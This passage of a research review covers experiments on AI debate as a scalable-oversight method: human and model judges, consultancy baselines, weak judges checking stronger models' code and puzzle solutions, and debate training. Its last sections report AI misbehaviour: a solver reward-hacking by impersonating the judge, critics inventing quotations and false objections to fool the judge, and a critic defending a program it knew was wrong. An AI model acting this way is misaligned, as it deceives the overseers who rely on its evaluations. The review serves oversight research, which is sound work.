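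However, differences in the judges' skill and practice could explain some of the ten-point gap between the final debate and consultancy scores. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The chosen judges didn't know much more about COVID-19, since the starting scores were similar, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. They had also had practice. Most of the gap came from the mainstream judges. Among the sceptics it was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

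The researchers repeated the experiment with 184 claims about climate change, using only AI judges. Consultants strongly swayed these judges in both directions, while debate gave steadier results. But about four fifths of the claims were true, so a judge who believed every claim would have scored around 80%.

### Asking judges what they believe first

Carro and colleagues wanted questions on which laypeople had weaker opinions. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people follow closely, such as exascale computing and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false, for 100 pairs in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

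Before a debate, participants said which of two general statements they believed, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between the two specific statements under debate, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it supported exploratory research and gave up. After the debate, they chose again.

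Comparing judges with a separate group who answer the questions without seeing the debate also separates what judges learned from what they already knew, but only on average. Asking each judge before and after the debate shows who changed their mind and in which direction.

Of the 507 participants, 92 judged an ordinary debate in this way. Thirty-eight of them (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right after it. Nineteen moved from the wrong answer to the right one, and four moved the other way.

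These changes matter because the judges started below 50%, so accuracy would have risen toward 50% even if the debate had simply confused everyone into guessing again. With guessing, though, about half of the 38 judges who started with the right answer would have abandoned it, and only four did.

Consultancy had no such effect. Of its 80 judges, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, but the group's average confidence still rose from 57% to 73%.

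Participants were told not to look anything up, so they could rely only on what they already knew and on whether an argument held together. In the supersonic debate, the truthful side pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. Anyone who remembers Concorde can reject the other side's claim that no such aircraft worked. Few people have a similar memory to help them judge claims about mirror proteins. Among judges who started with the wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, a large gain, but they were still wrong more often than right.

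AI judges gave mixed results. The larger models already answered between 85% and 93% of the questions correctly before the debate, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which was not statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 47.5%.

To make the AI judges less knowledgeable, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold a right or wrong general belief, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved to 60% and GPT-4o to 61%, while three other large models barely changed. The judges were to answer from the assigned point of view but abandon it if the debate gave them good enough reasons, so a judge that failed to improve may have been following the first instruction. Either way, a model pretending to be ignorant is a poor substitute for a person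 who lacks the knowledge.

### Cost, weak liars and disputed answers

AI debaters save much of the time that the original design required. One of the early OpenAI debates took many hours because the experts could take back moves in search of the best transcript, whereas Carro and colleagues generated 200 debates with a model. Suitable judges are still expensive to find. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people to find 68 judges, and spent nearly $2,000 on the survey alone.

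The lying debaters may still have been too weak, because neither Carro and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues trained their debaters to win. Irving and Askell worried that specialists might not lie well, though they thought experts in law, politics or philosophy might be exceptions. The same worry applies to language models. Carro and colleagues expected that two debaters might drift toward the same position in different words, so they required the lying side to stick to the false general statement. This keeps the liar from giving in but doesn't make it persuasive.

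Small sets of questions also limit what the experiments can show. Carro and colleagues had fewer judges in the ordinary debate condition than questions, so they can't say which kinds of question benefit from debate. Adding questions is slow because each needs a convincing false answer and someone qualified to check the true one.

Carro and colleagues took their true statements from reliable sources such as NASA but did not have specialists review them. One general statement they counted as true was that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs. A specialist might object that printing tissue is not the same as printing a working heart or kidney. The researchers put participants who doubted the statement in the group with "erroneous" beliefs, though some of them may have known more about the subject than the other participants.

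Specialists can catch mistakes like this only as far as their own knowledge goes. If an AI debater understands a question better than the field does, it may argue correctly for an answer that the field rejects. A judge who follows the better argument will then be marked wrong, and the debate will count as a failure even though it led the judge to the right answer.

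## Using stronger and weaker AI models on questions that can be checked

A computer can check the answers to some questions without relying on anyone's opinion. For example, it can run tests on a program or check the result of a calculation. These questions suit the third design, in which copies of a strong AI model debate before a weaker model and all of them see the same material. The answer key comes from a test suite, a program or a benchmark's published answers. Experimenters can run thousands of these debates without recruiting anyone.

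The judge can redo a calculation, trace a program line by line, or ignore the debaters and solve the problem itself. Debate therefore has to beat the direct-answer baseline, which is much harder than in experiments that hide a story from the judge, where almost any true statement about the story helps. A judge that already has the whole problem can become less accurate by listening to the debaters.

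### Early failures without hidden text

Khan and colleagues tried using stronger and weaker models on checkable questions before they turned to hidden stories. Of the three regimes they distinguished, only the information gap worked. The other two were a capability gap and a symmetric regime in which one model plays every role with the same information.

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten benchmarks, and it did worse than a single model on nine. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. To test a capability gap, they had GPT-4 debate before the weaker Claude 2, whose accuracy didn't improve. They suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments. On GPQA, the specialist science questions, the debaters knew too little to make a persuasive case. The models dated from 2023, and the researchers suggested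 trying again with better ones.

Debaters defending a false answer also tended to concede. Some even pointed out errors they had put into their own arguments, and rewriting the instructions didn't solve the problem.

If the debater defending the wrong answer always gave up, the judge would score 100% without weighing any arguments. Khan and colleagues therefore advised experimenters to choose debaters by how often they win when arguing both sides, not by judge accuracy. They also recommended giving both sides the same instructions, because a model that knows it is defending the wrong answer is more likely to give in.

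### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden article

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Five others covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge, common misconceptions and specialist science, with the same text shown to debaters and judge. The ninth used images that everyone could see.

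The researchers produced false answers differently for each type of question. For school mathematics, they had a model write 32 short programs per problem, then ran them to find one that gave the right answer and one that didn't. For logic puzzles, they took a correct chain of reasoning and swapped "is" with "is not". For multiple-choice questions, they generally picked a wrong option at random, which is easy but may produce an answer that convinces nobody.

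When only the debaters could read the article, every judge except Gemma 7B did better after a debate than alone, though all of them did better still when they could read it themselves. When nothing was hidden, only GPT-3.5 gained significantly from debate on the text tasks (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after a debate. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference.

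The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. In 6 of the 12 about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater picked a reading that suited its answer. A better judge might avoid the logical errors, but the ambiguous questions needed clearer wording.

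GPQA appears in both groups of tasks because its specialists wrote an explanation of each correct answer. In one version, Kenton and colleagues showed the explanation to the debaters, who could quote it to a judge that couldn't read it. In the other, nobody saw it and the debaters relied on what they knew. The judge working alone sees the same question in both versions, so the direct-answer baseline is the same and experimenters can compare the two gaps.

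The comparison is slightly confounded, though, because an explanation, unlike a story, is written to support the correct answer. The honest debater can quote it almost as an answer key, while the dishonest debater has little to quote.

### Letting the adviser choose a side

Debate beat consultancy in all three groups of tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat when the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore added two variants. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it would choose. In open debate, one debater does this and the other takes the opposite side. For both variants, the researchers selected existing conversations in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice, rather than generating new ones.

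The model's own answer was right on 88% of the questions with hidden articles, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. When the adviser could choose which answer to argue for, debate no longer had an advantage in overall accuracy. With hidden articles, judges did better with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy.

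Overall accuracy, however, makes a credulous judge look better than it is. Judges were much more accurate with open debate than with open consultancy on questions that the strong model got wrong, and slightly less accurate on questions it got right. If developers train a model on the judge's verdicts, the model is rewarded for every wrong answer the judge accepts, so debate's advantage on wrong answers may be worth the small loss on right ones.

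The agent score difference, introduced earlier as log p(true) − log p(false), avoids having to decide how often the adviser should be wrong. The logarithm becomes infinite if the judge ever gives an answer no chance at all, so in their own experiment Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used squared errors instead. Their formula simplifies to:

agent score difference = 2 × (p(true) − p(false))

With the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 used in the earlier example, the result is 0.4.

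One experiment used 100 school mathematics questions, with stronger models arguing for answers and GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some of the stronger models had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate gave the correct answer the largest advantage. Consultancy did worse than having the judge answer alone or showing it a single argument with no chance to ask questions. Conversing with the consultant seems to have made the judge easier to manipulate. The experiment was small and its only judge was a weak model, so the result may not hold for better judges.

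### Five pairs of models on code and puzzles

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a test in which neither side has to start from an answer it thinks is wrong. A proposer writes a solution to a problem, and a critic, the same model in another role, decides whether to agree. Both then argue for their positions over two rounds, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The full results are in their *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026).

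The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems, with hidden tests as the answer key, and 120 puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver must work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right. They chose these tasks because most of the benchmarks they looked at were either too easy for current models or had unreliable answer keys.

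They scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for accepting everything. F1 measures how well the judge identifies one class of solutions, such as the incorrect ones:

F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m)

The F1 score for incorrect solutions is 2h/(2h + f + m), where h is the number of incorrect solutions the judge rejects, f is the number of correct solutions it rejects, and m is the number of incorrect solutions it accepts. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the F1 score for correct solutions. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 80%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44, because its F1 is 160/180, or 0.89, for correct solutions and zero for incorrect ones.

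| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain in macro-F1 from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
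| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The "alone" columns give the share of problems that each model solved by itself. In the three successful pairs, debate helped mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. With the Gemini models, for example, the judge accepted a wrong solution in 18.3% of its verdicts after consultancy and 8.3% after debate.

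Two conditions separated the successful pairs from the others. First, the critic had to be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when it read the solution alone. Being better than the judge at solving problems was not enough, since the debater was better at this in all five pairs.

The judge also had to check the critic's claims. In the successful pairs, the judges had done their own checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after a debate. For gpt-oss-20B, this share fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges often summarised the critic's opinion without testing it.

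Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. With only five pairs, either condition could be a sign of more general ability. The rates of checking also come from an AI model's reading of the transcripts, and no person had verified that reading.

### A tree that cannot exist

One of the programming problems is to construct a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. If no such tree exists, the program should print "No".

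A three-node tree has only two possible shapes. If two nodes hang directly from the root, the sizes are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. If the nodes form a chain, the sizes are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. The minimum sum for n nodes is 2n − 1. The proposer's program rejected a request only when s was below n or above the maximum. When asked for three nodes and a sum of 3, it printed "Yes" and built a tree whose sum was 5.

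Without a critic, the judge accepted the program after checking that it worked on the sample cases. After the debate, it derived the true minimum, tried three nodes with a sum of 3 and rejected the program. Elasky and colleagues present this as a critic supplying an objection that the judge could check, but in the transcript printed in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic had formally agreed with the solution. While preparing its first speech, it worked out the 2n − 1 minimum and noticed the problem, but it kept defending the program because the rules didn't let it change sides. The judge may have picked up the point from that reasoning or found it independently. Either way, the example is better evidence that a judge needs to test new cases than that an open objection won the debate.

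In a gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

### How much of the gain is real?

The consultancy score depends heavily on the judge and its instructions. For the larger Qwen pair, the researchers tried simpler instructions that no longer told the judge to be suspicious of the proposer. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. It fell to 3.3 with a stronger judge and the original instructions, and to 1.9, no longer significant, with both changes. The debate score hardly moved in any of these tests, while the consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.82 with both changes. About half of the original gain therefore came from instructions that had made the judge worse at evaluating a solution without a critic.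 Experimenters need to tune consultancy, the comparison condition, as carefully as the debate.

Later speeches added little. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate at least 94% of the time. One round was also enough in some hidden-story experiments.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested questions on which two strong models disagreed and at least one was right. The questions came from GPQA and two other expert-level benchmarks. When the models had to defend their first answers, the weaker judge was right 49.2% of the time, about what it would score by picking one of the two answers at random. When the models could look for the source of their disagreement and change their minds, the judge was right 62.1% of the time.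 Jiang and colleagues assume the models are broadly honest, so this gain from cooperation doesn't show what would happen if one of them tried to deceive the judge.

### Faulty tests and lucky answers

A program can apply an answer key consistently even when the key is wrong. One task in BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, calls for a series covering a range of dates, including the start and end dates. For 1 to 10 January, the series should cover ten days, but the test required nine. Two debaters wrote sensible programs that the judge accepted, but both programs failed the test. An automated review found at least one possible fault in 57% of the benchmark's tasks.

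Such faults can hurt debate more than other methods. The critic gains by truthfully pointing out that a good program will fail a bad test, and a judge looking for real mistakes in the program will be marked wrong. The researchers used debate transcripts to find and repair many of the faulty tasks, but ran their main experiments on other problems.

Pilot debates on mathematics problems with known final answers went badly because the models often reached the correct answer through steps that made no sense. To find out whether the models had memorised the answers, Elasky and colleagues collected olympiad problems published in the previous few months, and the same thing happened. They concluded that the written steps did not reflect how the models had found their answers.

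When an answer key covers only the final answer, a good objection can lead the judge to a verdict that is scored as wrong. For example, a critic may prove that the third step of a solution is false, and a sensible judge may then reject the solution even though its final number is correct. In one pilot debate, the proposer assumed without proof which sequence would produce the extreme value. The critic missed this gap, the main one in the solution, but was rewarded because the final answer was right. The researchers now want to use marking schemes that give credit for individual steps.

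### What happens when the debaters train

Nearly all the models described so far in this section had not been trained to debate. In the training experiment that Kenton and colleagues reported in August 2026, mentioned earlier for its word limits, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model played both solver and critic on competition mathematics problems. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained and voted eight times on each solution. If it voted to accept a solution six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the answer key to measure the results but not to train the models.

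Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, a problem known as reward hacking. Its answers improved at first, then got worse while its rewards kept rising. It began inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained such remarks.

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas it fell without a critic. This stability is useful on problems that have no answer key, where developers wouldn't know when to stop training.

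Early in training, critics often conceded, but by the end they rarely did, even when their instructions told them to confirm correct solutions. They learned to find real gaps in the mathematics, but also to quibble about wording. The word limits kept them from winning just by writing more. But when the judge had to answer briefly and without reasoning first, critics invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often failed to catch them. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with false objections.

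Letting the solver reply raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached without a reply. The normal judge gained nothing from the reply, which may help explain why replies made so little difference in earlier experiments.

This experiment also scored only final answers. That is enough to show whether the solver improved, but it makes the judge's task harder. A solver that makes a false step may still reach the correct answer, so a judge who finds the error still has to work out what the correct answer is.

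In a final test, the researchers used the answer key to train critics on a fixed set of solutions. The critics learned to classify the solutions accurately themselves, but they improved only slowly when their reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for good arguments to be rewarded reliably.
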